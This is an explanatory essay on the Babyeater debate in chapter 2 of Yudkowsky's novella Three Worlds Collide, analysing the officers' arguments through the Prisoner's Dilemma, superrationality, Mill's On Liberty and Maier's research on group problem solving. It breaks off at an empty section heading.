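# The Babyeater debate in "War and/or Peace", chapter 2 of Yudkowsky's Three Worlds Collide

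## The story, the ship and the Babyeaters

"War and/or Peace" is the second chapter of *Three Worlds Collide*, a science-fiction novella that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2009. Yudkowsky is an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence and, according to The New Atlantis (2009), a founder of the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the chapter, the officers of a human starship have just learned that the aliens they met a day earlier eat most of their own children and regard this as the highest good. The officers argue over whether to attack the aliens, leave them in peace or force them to change.

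### Publication and purpose

The novella first ran as a serial on Overcoming Bias, the blog of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The blogger nameandnature (2008) described the blog's subject as cognitive bias, the systematic mistakes that human minds make. Yudkowsky posted an introduction and the first chapter on 30 January 2009, "War and/or Peace" on 31 January, and another part each day until the epilogue on 6 February, according to the archive at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion site LessWrong. All eight parts are now on LessWrong, which did not exist when the serial began. One reader complained that fiction was wrong for Overcoming Bias and should wait for the new site. Yudkowsky replied that the site wasn't ready and that people were already asking him what values aliens might have.

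The novelist Peter Watts recommended the serial while it was still running. He remarked that the crew are sure that eating babies is wrong but have a surprisingly hard time explaining why (*In Praise of Baby-Eating*, 2009).

That difficulty is close to the novella's point. Yudkowsky says in his note to it that he wrote it to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics" and other matters of rational conduct. Ethics is about what people ought to do, while metaethics is about what the word "ought" means and whether anything in the world makes a moral claim true or false. A naturalistic answer has to fit a world made up of natural facts, such as facts about brains and how they evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* points out that many philosophers reserve the label for the stronger view that objective moral facts exist and are themselves natural facts.

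Yudkowsky had set out his own version in an earlier post, *The Meaning of Right*, where he tried to explain the word "should" by asking how a certain cognitive algorithm feels from inside. *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, which he posted three days after the epilogue, makes the implication for aliens plainer. There he considers humans who have no capacity to hurt when they see someone else hurting. He thinks they would be asking a different question from "What should we do?", not getting that question wrong. He writes their question as "What should* we do?", and for them keeping slaves might be perfectly all right*. The Babyeaters, as the crew calls the aliens, are an extended example of minds that ask a different question.

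Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow blogger, objected to making moral arguments through fiction, because a good writer can shift people's moral beliefs by choosing which dilemmas they meet and in what order. He preferred to read academics who argue openly. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the explicit arguments before the story, and that fiction conveys what it is like to live through a situation, which he considers a valid form of moral argument. Hanson's objection still partly applies to chapter 2, because Yudkowsky chose every fact that the officers reason from.

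### The encounter at the nova

The story takes place in a future where artificial intelligence never worked, but people travel faster than light along "starlines", wormholes that appear near stars. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the science vessel *Impossible Possible World* leaves the human colony at Huygens to investigate a starline that flared up and then subsided. It arrives in the debris of a recent nova and finds another ship already there, a twenty-sided solid of perfect mirrors.

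Both ships are sitting in radiation that would kill an unprotected crew. The alien ship reflects the radiation, while the human ship absorbs it and dumps it into its reactor. The reactor runs on a fictional process called the Alderson reaction, which also powers the humans' jumps between stars. The human ship's pilot hurriedly explains that a ship with such a reactor can also emit a beam that stops the reaction on another ship. The aliens have such a reactor too. If they fired first, the human absorbers would fail and the radiation would roast everyone aboard at once.

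A deflector, which the officers in chapter 2 call "shields", would guard against the beam. The aliens' reaction is about a tenth as strong as the humans', and the pilot judges that the humans could break any shield the aliens put up. So each ship can destroy the other by striking first, but raising shields would help only the humans. The aliens have left theirs down. The human commander has the pilot prepare a deflector but orders him not to switch it on.

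Instead of firing, the aliens send petabytes of data, apparently their ship's whole archive, followed by a short text. The humans share no language with them, so they rely on an old program that looks for points of contact between human and alien texts and images, then maps meanings between the two. It reports 70% confidence in its translation, and the officer who runs it warns that the result could be a total bug. Part of the first message is translated as "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies." The humans laugh and send back texts and recordings of their own, withholding the engineering behind any technology less than a hundred years old.

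A later LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, complains that nobody in the novella checks whether the species understand one another, for instance by paraphrasing the other side's position and asking whether the paraphrase is right. A commenter replied that the translator is in effect a superintelligent AI, but that can't be right, because the story's first sentence rules AI out. The post's complaint is fair about the finer points of alien thought but weaker about the central fact that the aliens eat their children. A day after first contact, the commander opens the meeting by asking for any reasonable interpretation on which they don't. The officers have by then watched many recordings of adults doing it, and they can't find such an interpretation unless the entire archive is fiction.

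### The Babyeaters

The aliens are tall, crystalline and insect-like. Their brains are much smaller and denser than human ones, so a child with a tiny body already has a brain of full adult size. The children can think and speak, and they protest while the adults eat them. "Preteens" would have been a better translation than "babies", but the crew keeps calling the species Babyeaters. A parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. Killing the rest is called the winnowing. The parents love these children, and they consider the act noble because it requires overcoming that love.

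The ship's expert on alien minds reconstructs how this came about. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as fish do, and left their survival to chance. When they were only about as clever as chimpanzees, they began farming crystal and formed tribes to guard their land. Each tribe kept its young together in a pen to feed them, but there was never enough crystal for all of them.

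The pen put each parent's interest in conflict with the tribe's. A parent who put more children into it could expect more of them to survive, so no parent had a reason to hold back. Yet the tribe raised more young to adulthood if it thinned them out early and spent its food and attention on the rest. Evolution does not ordinarily favour restraint for the good of a group of non-relatives, because a cheat who shows no restraint leaves more descendants. The Babyeaters removed that advantage through punishment, treating a parent who hid a child, or who merely went easy on their own during the winnowing, as human tribes treat traitors.

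As Babyeater societies grew more complex, honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe evolved from the emotions that had first enforced the winnowing. Humans would recognise many of these virtues. But the Babyeater word for "good" still literally means "to eat children", and the same symbol means both "wrong" and "mercy".

Readers questioned this history as soon as it appeared. A commenter addressed as Carl argued that parents sharing a pen would do best to put all their effort into spawning and leave the farming to others, and that a tribe that punished idle farmers would outgrow one that only ate its surplus young, so mass winnowing should disappear. Yudkowsky replied that evolution often misses improvements that look simple, and that spawning infants takes few resources compared with feeding them as they grow. He also admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens and "wrote the bottom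 line first", fitting the explanation to it afterwards. Carl's biological argument is probably the stronger one, but this hardly matters for chapter 2, because the officers' dilemma depends on what the Babyeaters value now, however they came to value it. Yudkowsky cared more about creating a conflict of "Good and Good", in which the Babyeaters were not orcs whom the humans could simply fight.

Punishment pervades the rest of Babyeater life too. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness. When someone spares a wrongdoer, they can imagine only that he is protecting an ally, wants a puppet, or is too lazy or cowardly to take revenge. They also punish those who fail to punish. This helps explain their first message. The program may have translated "you are good" as "you eat babies", or the aliens may have literally believed that humans eat babies just because the humans had held their fire.

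For most of the Babyeaters' history, their wars were wars of extermination. The scientific method ended these wars by introducing the idea of a reasonable mistake: someone who reasons well from too little data can reach a false conclusion without having an inherent flaw that calls for death. The Babyeaters came to think that when a large group all went wrong together, the error was probably of this kind. Not everyone accepted that science was moral, and in the last Babyeater war those who used it killed all those who did not. Since then the Babyeaters have had centuries of peace and a strong taboo against war between tribes, though they still execute individual heretics.

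Hunger no longer explains the winnowing, since the Babyeaters eventually had the technology to alter their bodies and bear one child at a time. They chose not to, because by then they saw the winnowing as the central truth of life. In most of their science fiction, the aliens also eat their children. In a few stories, the aliens are monsters who don't, and the heroes have to exterminate them. By the end of the first chapter, the Babyeaters have received enough human material to work out which kind of alien the humans are, and they have sent nothing since the humans began transmitting.

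### The officers at the table

The debate takes place in the Command Conference, the body of officers that runs the ship. "Lord" and "Lady" are professional titles earned by practising one occupation for a hundred years. Lord Akon, a career administrator, chairs the conference and decided to send the Babyeaters human texts. The Lord Pilot is responsible for the shields and the weapon. The Lady Sensory runs the ship's instruments and announces each new arrival and message. The Lord Programmer operates the translator.

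The Xenopsychologist supplies nearly everything the others know about Babyeater minds. She was a Lady Psychologist until the aliens appeared. As the first member of a new profession, she is now an apprentice and in theory too junior to sit at the table. The Master of Fandom has been reading the Babyeaters' literature, and the Ship's Engineer has been studying their brains.

The Ship's Confessor, who wears a hood that hides his face, belongs to an order that guards the sanity of decision-makers. Its members swear not to interfere in politics, so he can stop the officers from reasoning badly but may not tell them what to want.

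### The course of chapter 2

The chapter opens with the Pilot on his feet, demanding shields. Akon replies that the Babyeaters could kill this crew but not wipe out humanity, and that leaving the shields down keeps a peaceful outcome possible. The Lady Sensory, provoked by the word "peaceful", asks about the Babyeater children. When the Master of Fandom starts to say that one can't impose human standards on aliens, she slaps him, and the Confessor takes hold of her arm. The Master suggests that the children may want to die this way. The Xenopsychologist tells him that they run from their parents and are a lot like human children.

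The Pilot now takes the Lady Sensory's side. He wants to destroy the alien ship, go home, raise an army and rescue the children. The Master asks what will happen when the children grow up, and the Pilot has no answer that the others will accept. Akon refuses to fire on a ship that has not fired on them. He appeals to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. The Pilot threatens to have him voted out of command.

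The Engineer then reports that a child's brain resists digestion much longer than its body does, and takes about a month to die, probably in considerable pain. Three of the officers vomit. The Pilot swears that if human society lets this go on, he will leave it and bring an army of his own, and the Lady Sensory joins him. Akon stands up to confront him. The Pilot, who is four inches taller, quotes the anti-slavery campaigner Thomas Clarkson and promises to burn down anyone who gets in his way.

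The Confessor shouts "Hold." He rules that the Pilot has offended against sanity by declaring a crusade without saying what it is for, and he tells the officers to keep discussing the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The Master asks whether it would be acceptable for humanity to split after that. The Confessor replies that this would be politics and none of his business.

They are interrupted by a two-megabyte message in which the Babyeaters try to persuade humans to eat their own children. The officers go through some of its arguments with horror and amusement, and Akon wonders aloud whether to mark it as spam. The Confessor thinks at least one of them should give it an honest reading. Before they vote on anything, the Lady Sensory, pale and trembling, reports that a third ship has entered the system. In chapter 3, the officers learn that it belongs to the Super Happy People, a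 species that is far more powerful than humanity and wants to end all suffering.

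## Whether to fire first

The Pilot at first asks only to raise the shields, because he can't see what the humans gain by leaving them down. He proposes an attack only after the Lady Sensory has brought up the children. He argues that if the humans destroyed the Babyeater ship, it could not warn the other Babyeaters, and a human army could take them by surprise. He admits that many Babyeaters would die, but says that each year they kill ten times as many children as there are adults.

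Akon's answer, that the Babyeaters couldn't wipe out humanity, depends on their being less advanced. The Master of Fandom agrees, provided they aren't much cleverer than they seem. So Akon thinks he is risking one ship to preserve whatever chance of peace there is. That is a little optimistic, because humanity could survive and still lose far more than one crew. If the Babyeaters followed the starline back, they would come out at Huygens, and most colonies lie a single jump from Earth, according to *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*.

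Akon's first argument against attacking is that the Babyeaters haven't raised shields. The Pilot shouts that this is because shields would make no difference, which is a fair objection, since the humans could break them. Akon then offers better evidence, that the Babyeaters haven't fired. Holding fire is risky for them, because they can guess what humanity could do to them, and their safest course may be to kill this crew and run, hoping that no other ship follows. Akon thinks they are risking their whole species to spare one ship, and have kept doing so even after learning that humans don't eat babies. He is guessing about what they have learned, but their later message urging humans to start eating babies supports his guess.

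He also argues that whoever shoots first will bring war back to two societies that have been at peace for centuries. He adds that the two ships are in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The true Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory because of nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker later added the name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. They get early parole if both confess and token sentences if both stay silent.

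Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. Each robber's four possible results have standard names: temptation (T) for defecting alone, reward (R) for joint cooperation, punishment (P) for joint defection and the sucker's payoff (S) for cooperating alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when both players rank them T > R > P > S. Defection then dominates, meaning that each robber does better by confessing whatever the other does, because T beats R and P beats S. But R also beats P, so both robbers do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

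In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the usual story of two prisoners hides the difficulty because people can't really pretend to be selfish. Most would feel bad about sending a partner to prison, so they prefer both staying silent to getting away with a betrayal, and the only question left is whether the partner feels the same. To bring the dilemma back, he looked for a case where the player has a moral reason to defect.

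In his example, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humanity can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximizer, a being from another dimension that cares about nothing except the number of paperclips in its own universe and wants the substance to make more. The two have never met before and never will again. Each gets one chance to grab extra substance for itself, but grabbing destroys some of it. Yudkowsky sets the payoffs as follows:

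| | Humanity cooperates | Humanity defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer cooperates** | 2 billion people cured, 2 paperclips made | 3 billion people cured, no paperclips made |
| **Maximizer defects** | Nobody cured, 3 paperclips made | 1 billion people cured, 1 paperclip made |

Whatever the other side does, humanity saves another billion people by defecting, and the maximizer gains another paperclip. If both defect, one billion people live and the maximizer gets one paperclip, half of what each side would get if both cooperated. Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make readers indignant that anyone would weigh a billion lives against a couple of paperclips. He ended by asking what people who pride themselves on cooperating would do here, but didn't answer. When a reader said he would defect, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would defect himself.

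Akon's speech in chapter 2 repeats the end of this essay almost word for word. The question in both is whether to cooperate when you really do want the highest payoff, and when "it seems right to defect even if the other player" does not. In both, "all the rest of the logic" stays the same. The essay leaves this question unanswered, but Akon answers it by asking whether the officers want to live in a universe of cooperation or defection.

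### The table for the two ships

Carl Shulman, the reader who doubted the evolutionary history of the winnowing, remarked that an author can use "magic starship physics" to create a Prisoner's Dilemma without trouble. It is harder than that to show that this standoff is one. With the humans again in the columns, the outcomes are roughly these:

| | Humans hold | Humans fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters hold** | Both crews live. Peace remains possible, and the winnowing goes on for now. | The Babyeater crew dies. The humans go home and can attack by surprise. |
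| **Babyeaters fire** | The human crew dies. The Babyeaters flee and hope that nobody follows. | Perhaps both crews die. The chapter never considers this case. |

On the human side, the Pilot and the Lady Sensory clearly prefer the top right outcome to the top left. The human preference in the bottom row is less clear. If the Babyeaters are going to fire anyway, the human crew probably dies whether or not it fires back. Firing back is presumably better, because it would at least stop the aliens from carrying home what they have learned about humanity, but nobody in the chapter says so.

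For the Babyeaters, the worst outcome is to hold fire while the humans attack. If they care only about survival, the best is to fire while the humans hold. A Prisoner's Dilemma also requires them to prefer peace between the ships to mutual destruction, and they may not. If both ships hold fire, the humans can go home and return with an army, whereas if both crews die, nobody reports where the Babyeaters live. A species that cared only about surviving might well choose to lose the ship. Akon stresses how much the Babyeaters are risking to show how honourable they are, but the greater the risk, the less certain it is that they would gain from mutual restraint.

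Akon's own preferences don't fit the game either. The economist Robin Hanson commented under *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma* that the numbers in a payoff table should already include everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. By that rule, Akon's horror of bringing war back and his refusal to kill people who have spared him both belong in the table. With those included, he prefers mutual restraint to a successful first strike, so he no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma.

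Akon faces what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each does best to hunt the stag if he is sure of the other, and to settle for a hare if he isn't. The obstacle is now doubt about the other side rather than temptation to betray it. Akon's case is therefore stronger without the comparison he is proudest of, because the Babyeaters have had at least a day to fire and haven't, which is good evidence against that doubt.

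### Reasons to cooperate in a real dilemma

That won't persuade the Pilot, who does prefer the first strike. Suppose the officers agree with him and the Babyeaters' preferences also fit the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single game with simultaneous moves, firing is then the better choice whatever the other ship does. Asking what kind of universe people want to live in doesn't help, because the officers control only one of the two ships. Akon needs some connection between what the humans do and what they can expect from the Babyeaters.

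Reciprocity gives Akon a moral reason to hold fire, since the Babyeaters have in a sense moved first by holding theirs, but it gives him little selfish reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to give it tomorrow. His neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. Repeated dealings can solve the problem, because someone who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. In the standoff at the nova, however, a successful first shot would kill the only Babyeaters who know about it.

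The argument from reputation has the same weakness if nobody is watching. The officers know of no third species while they argue, but relying on that would have been risky. Another ship arrives at the end of the chapter, and if they had fired, its crew might have found the human ship beside the newly wrecked Babyeater ship.

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, proposed a third answer, which he called superrationality. If the dilemma has a rational answer, he argued, it must be the same for every rational player, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39. Rational players in the same position will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each is better off if all cooperate, so each should cooperate. Their choices match because they work through the same problem, not because one choice causes another. The argument also requires that each player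 can rely on the others to see this.

The argument holds even if the players aren't perfect copies. If the paperclip maximizer makes the same choice as humanity with probability q, humanity saves 2q billion people on average by cooperating and 3 − 2q billion by defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above three quarters. Critics reply that this confuses evidence with influence, because humanity can't change what the maximizer will do, and defecting saves another billion people either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both views still have committed supporters. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a decision theory that favours cooperation between players who reason alike. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on their paper to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong.

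Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent him a single C or D, which he played against the choices of the other nineteen. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Some of those six hadn't followed his reasoning either. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter's friends didn't reason alike even though they had all read the same letter, so a crew can hardly count on crystalline aliens it met the day before to reason as it does. In chapter 1, when Akon wants to return the aliens' apparent goodwill, the Confessor tells him that he assumes too much.

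The stakes at the nova are also unequal, since one side is risking a ship and the other perhaps its species. This is a problem for Hofstadter's argument, which relies on the players being in the same position. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma with skewed payoff matrix*, a 2010 LessWrong post, argues that when the outcomes matter more to one side, a superrational player can reasonably cooperate while expecting the other to defect, or defect while expecting the other to cooperate.

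Another LessWrong post, *Babyeater's Dilemma* (2011), rules out reciprocity and reputation by removing contact between the species. It imagines ten civilisations too far apart to meet, each of which cares about what happens on all ten worlds. Each civilisation values a world run by its own values at 10, a world run by another's values at 1, and a world run on a compromise at 3. If each pursues its own values, each gets 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If all compromise, each gets 10 × 3 = 30. A commenter objected that defecting is still the only rational choice, because no civilisation's choice affects another's, unless one accepts a special theory like Yudkowsky's. Oesterheld takes the opposite side in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extending superrationality to civilisations elsewhere in the multiverse.

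DiGiovanni (2023) offers a more recent criticism in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a post about conflict between advanced AI systems that links to the novella's first chapter. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds several of the usual arguments for this overconfident. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they notice, so neither can assume that its own choice determines the other's.

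He also distinguishes the Prisoner's Dilemma from bargaining. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and they can reach it if each believably promises to cooperate provided the other does. In bargaining, they disagree about which peace to have. DiGiovanni suggests that the true Prisoner's Dilemma is often "True Chicken". In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Each therefore has a reason to commit to driving straight, even though a crash is the worst result for both.

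Akon declares that humanity will not be the first to defect, but the Babyeaters have no reason to believe a promise that his own officers may overturn. The Pilot has just told him that the officers will vote him out and fire. Even if the promise held, it would settle only whether the humans fire first. The two sides would still disagree about the terms of peace, because the humans want one without the winnowing and the Babyeaters want one in which everybody winnows.

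### The norm behind the Babyeaters' restraint

The chapter gives a different explanation of why the Babyeaters hold their fire. According to the Xenopsychologist, they won't shoot until they decide that the humans have "defected from the norm", because shooting first would offend something like a sense of honour. This counts against superrationality, because if the Babyeaters are following an evolved code, they will hold their fire whatever the humans secretly decide, and the officers' choice is no evidence about theirs. It supports a kind of reciprocity if the norm is that nobody attacks those who haven't attacked. The Babyeaters' first message, which praised the humans for not having "kicked" them, fits that reading.

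The Babyeaters' most important norm is the winnowing, and by now they know that humans don't eat their children. They may be holding back because they regard this as a reasonable mistake, which would also explain why they send an argument instead of attacking. In that case, the humans are safe only until the Babyeaters conclude that they are flawed rather than misinformed, and laughing off the argument might hasten that conclusion. Akon has good reason not to fire now, but less reason to trust that the Babyeaters will keep holding back.

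The Pilot's original request for shields seems more reasonable than its reception suggests. Shields would protect the crew if the Babyeaters changed their minds, without killing anyone. They might also look like preparation for an attack, which is presumably why Akon refuses. The officers never ask how a Babyeater would interpret shields, and they start arguing about firing before anyone has considered defence separately.

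### The children's place in the game

The Lady Sensory's objection would remain even if the Babyeaters were certain never to shoot. She asks Akon what he would say if human children were being eaten. He looks away at a viewscreen, starts talking about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and never answers her. The children harmed by his peace are not players in that game. He may owe the adults on the other ship something for sparing his crew, but it is hard to see why their children should suffer for it.

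Game theory can take account of the children only through the preferences of players who care about them. Once those preferences are counted, the two sides may no longer share an interest in peace. In Yudkowsky's essay, the maximizer's paperclips do humanity no harm in themselves. Here, a lasting peace would let the Babyeaters continue the winnowing, which is what the Lady Sensory most wants to stop. By the Pilot's figure, the winnowing kills as many Babyeaters in about five weeks as would die in a war that killed every adult. Someone who counts deaths this way, and expects a war to end the winnowing, could reasonably prefer the war. For that person, mutual cooperation is worse than mutual defection, so Akon's argument fails.

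This is the best objection to Akon, but it counts against a permanent peace more than against holding fire that day. Destroying one ship would not in itself save any children, but it would preserve the element of surprise. If the humans held their fire, they could go home and let the rest of humanity decide, but the Babyeaters would also go home and warn their own people. The chapter doesn't say how much a warning would help them against a much more powerful enemy. If it would help only a little, even someone as horrified as the Lady Sensory could agree with Akon about not firing first. If a rescue would depend on surprise, the Pilot's case is much stronger, but he hasn't yet worked out what his army would do with the Babyeaters after winning.

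## Whether and how to stop the killing of the children

Even if the officers hold their fire, they still have to decide what to do about the winnowing. The Master of Fandom doubts that it is their business.

### Whether outsiders may judge

The Lady Sensory cuts off the Master's remark about human standards with a slap, which doesn't answer it. As the Confessor tells her, violence "doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood". The Xenopsychologist does answer the Master's narrower suggestion that the children may want to die, saying that they run away and that evolution would have weeded out any who wanted to be eaten. The children have not yet developed the adults' emotions, including the urge to kill anyone who breaks the group's code.

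The adult Babyeaters think the children should die, and the children disagree, so humans who intervened would not be overriding a single Babyeater standard. Taking the children's side still relies on the human belief that a victim's wishes count for more than the killer's. But leaving the Babyeaters alone would mean respecting only the adults' wishes. An adult might answer that every adult once faced the winnowing as a child, and that nearly all of them came to approve of it. That is weak evidence of consent, because only about one child in a hundred survives to adulthood.

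The Lady Sensory also asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children just because they wanted to. The Pilot says no, and agrees with her that it makes no difference whose children they are. It makes no difference to the child, but it does make some difference to who may act, because humans protecting their own children would be repelling an attack, while humans protecting Babyeater children would be interfering in another society.

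John Stuart Mill, whom the chapter doesn't mention, considered a similar question at the end of the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). A writer of his day had proposed a "civilizade", in place of a crusade, to end polygamy among the Mormons. Mill disapproved of polygamy, but he denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised. He thought strangers should stay out as long as the sufferers don't ask other communities for help, everyone directly affected seems satisfied, and anyone unhappy with the community's ways is free to leave.

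The Babyeater children are plainly not satisfied, and they can't leave. Mill's exception, read literally, doesn't cover them because they haven't asked humans for help. But they have never heard of humans, and they do beg their parents to stop. Presumably Mill cared about a request because it would show that the victims objected, and the recordings already show that. He also says early in *On Liberty* that his principle is meant for adults and that children need protection from injury by others. His argument therefore gives the Master little support.

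### The plans and the winnowing arithmetic

The Pilot wants to invade and take the children away. The Master asks what will happen when the children grow up. The Pilot's own figure makes this question harder than either of them seems to notice.

If ten children die each year for every adult, a population of one million adults would kill ten million children a year, or about 27,000 a day. A war that killed every adult would kill as many Babyeaters as 36 or 37 days of winnowing. This comparison counts an adult's death and a child's equally. It leaves out human casualties and any children who die in the fighting, and assumes that the war ends the winnowing for good.

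After a victory, the same figure weakens his argument. If the million adults survived and kept breeding at the old rate, the humans would have ten million children in their care after one year and a hundred million after ten. If the humans released only the first year's children once grown, and these bred and winnowed as their parents had, the released Babyeaters would kill a hundred million children a year, ten times as many as the whole species killed before the war. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every rescued child survives, finds enough to eat and breeds as fast as its parents. Even so, a rescue can't work unless the humans also control how the Babyeaters breed or change what they want.

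Exterminating the Babyeaters would end the winnowing and would soon have prevented more deaths than it caused. But it would also kill the children whom the Pilot set out to save, which is a good reason not to decide by a simple count of deaths. The Master has read the Babyeaters' stories without understanding them, but he insists that the Babyeaters aren't evil. He asks the Pilot whether he too will be punished, for not wanting to punish them.

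Permanent human rule would spare the species. The Confessor describes it as keeping the remaining Babyeaters "in despair under our law", and in the next chapter Akon thinks of it as a prison with a suicide watch. Humans would have to supervise every birth for as long as the Babyeaters existed.

The Pilot then suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they bear one child at a time, which would solve the problem of numbers. The Xenopsychologist objects that they would grow up loathing themselves because they couldn't eat babies, and that it would be kinder to kill them. She is probably right about the loathing if the humans change the aliens' bodies but not their values. It is much less certain that killing them would be kinder, because people who loathe themselves often still want to live.

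In chapter 5, the rest of the crew proposes changing the Babyeaters' values as well, which nobody suggests in chapter 2. They plan to ask the Super Happy People whether they can alter the children's minds so that the children never want to eat their own young. The humans would sterilise the adults and imprison those who resisted. If prison cost too much, they would kill most of the adults and keep enough alive to pass on their culture. This avoids the self-loathing, but the humans would have made the children unable to share the central belief of the culture they inherited.

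In the first chapter, the Lady Sensory had suggested persuading the Babyeaters to stop. The Xenopsychologist warned her that success might be a disaster, because a species that cannot forgive would hunt down and exterminate itself if it came to believe it had done something so wrong.

The remaining option is to do nothing. Akon later tells the Super Happy People that the officers found this unacceptable. One LessWrong commenter didn't believe humans would react this way and expected them to express extreme indignation but do nothing more, arguing that a species survives only if it is slow to act against moralities it abhors. Another reader pointed to the long history of violence over religion and ideology. The first replied that economic or other interests were usually behind such conflicts, which the second thought was more cynical than the evidence justified.

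The Confessor makes much the same prediction in chapter 4. He tells Akon that people would be outraged until they worked out what they would have to sacrifice, then wait for somebody else to act, and then get used to the deaths. Akon answers that the Pilot and the Lady Sensory were ready to leave human society over it. The history of abolition partly supports each of them. Britain didn't outlaw its slave trade until more than twenty years after Thomas Clarkson began campaigning against it, but it then kept warships off West Africa for decades to stop slave trading by others. A prediction that humans would do nothing also doesn't show that doing nothing would be right.

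### The Confessor's ruling

The Confessor stops the Pilot's crusade because the Pilot hasn't said how he will change things "and to what". The Pilot needs to know how his rescue ends because it could lead to more killing than it prevented, whereas a person who pulls a child out of a river needn't plan the rest of the child's life.

The ruling is harder on the Pilot than on Akon. Leaving the Babyeaters alone also has an end state, in which the winnowing continues indefinitely, but the Confessor doesn't make anyone defend it.

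He tells the others to discuss the problem before proposing solutions, yet he complains that the Pilot has no complete plan. These demands are compatible if he means that nobody should commit to a plan yet, and that whoever eventually does must think it through.

The Confessor will not judge the officers' goal, because he guards "sanity, not morality". He warns them that they may lose whatever they are willing to trade away, whether that is human unity, peace or the survival of the Babyeaters. If they accept the loss, he has no objection. By this standard, even genocide could be sane if the people who ordered it had faced what they were doing and still wanted it.

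The advice to hold off on proposing solutions comes from the psychologist Norman Maier, who noticed that members of a group propose solutions at once, become attached to their own, and never get to better ones. Yudkowsky had recommended Maier's advice in *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007), quoting a passage from a 1988 book by Robyn Dawes.

Dawes describes a role-playing experiment about three workers who rotate among three jobs. The most capable worker insists on rotating because he is easily bored. An efficiency expert says that output would rise by 20% if they stopped rotating and the most capable worker took the hardest job. Most groups immediately argued over whether productivity or boredom mattered more. Groups that Maier told to discuss the problem first were much more likely to find a third option, in which the two more capable workers swap jobs and the least capable stays with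 the easiest. That raises output by 19% and still gives two of the three some variety.

One reader commented under *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* that they had looked for this experiment in Maier's publications and found nothing that matched, though the search wasn't exhaustive. Dawes thought the rule helped groups he led, but admitted he had no objective way to judge.

Maier's *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967), a review that draws mostly on studies by him and his colleagues, provides better evidence. They scored each solution proposed in small leaderless groups by subtracting the number of critical comments from the number of favourable ones. The first solution to reach a score of 15 was adopted about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality. When experimenters asked groups that had settled on a solution to find another, the second tended to be better. Maier also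 reports that a leader who delays the rush to solutions gets better ones, which the members accept more readily. He adds that people who defend rival solutions are often trying to solve different problems. That fits the Pilot, who wants to stop the winnowing, and Akon, who wants to prevent a war.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt later found support for a related point in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010). They used tasks in which each member has different information and the group must combine it to identify the best option. Participants who first heard invented reports of the others' preferences were less likely to find the best option than those who heard none, because they paid less attention to the information that followed. According to the British Psychological Society, groups also did worse when they opened a discussion by sharing their own preferences.

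Dawes says it is easy to show that the rule works when a problem has an objectively good solution. The officers disagree about what a good solution would be, and discussion may only make their disagreement clearer. But they also lack facts that discussion could bring out, such as whether anyone can change what a Babyeater child grows up to want. At the Pilot's rate, nearly three children die for every hundred adults with each day of delay. The army he proposes doesn't exist yet, though, so a day's argument aboard the ship need not delay it by much.

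### Clarkson's own words

Before the Confessor stops him, the Pilot quotes Clarkson as saying in 1785 that it is time "to see this calamity to its end". Clarkson's account, in his 1808 history of the abolition of the slave trade, is a little different. He had won a Cambridge prize for an essay against slavery and was riding to London, troubled by what he had learned. Near Wadesmill in Hertfordshire, he sat down by the road and thought that, if the essay was true, "it was time some person should see these calamities to their end".

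The Pilot closely paraphrases something Clarkson thought, not something he said in a speech, and drops Clarkson's condition. Clarkson later collected testimony and evidence about the trade, and the committee he helped found in 1787 discussed whether to attack slavery itself or only the trade. It chose the trade, fearing that it would lose everything if it attempted both. The Pilot adopts Clarkson's resolve before doing any of this work, so Clarkson's campaign meets the Confessor's standard much better than the Pilot's appeal does.

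### The Super Happy People's reform

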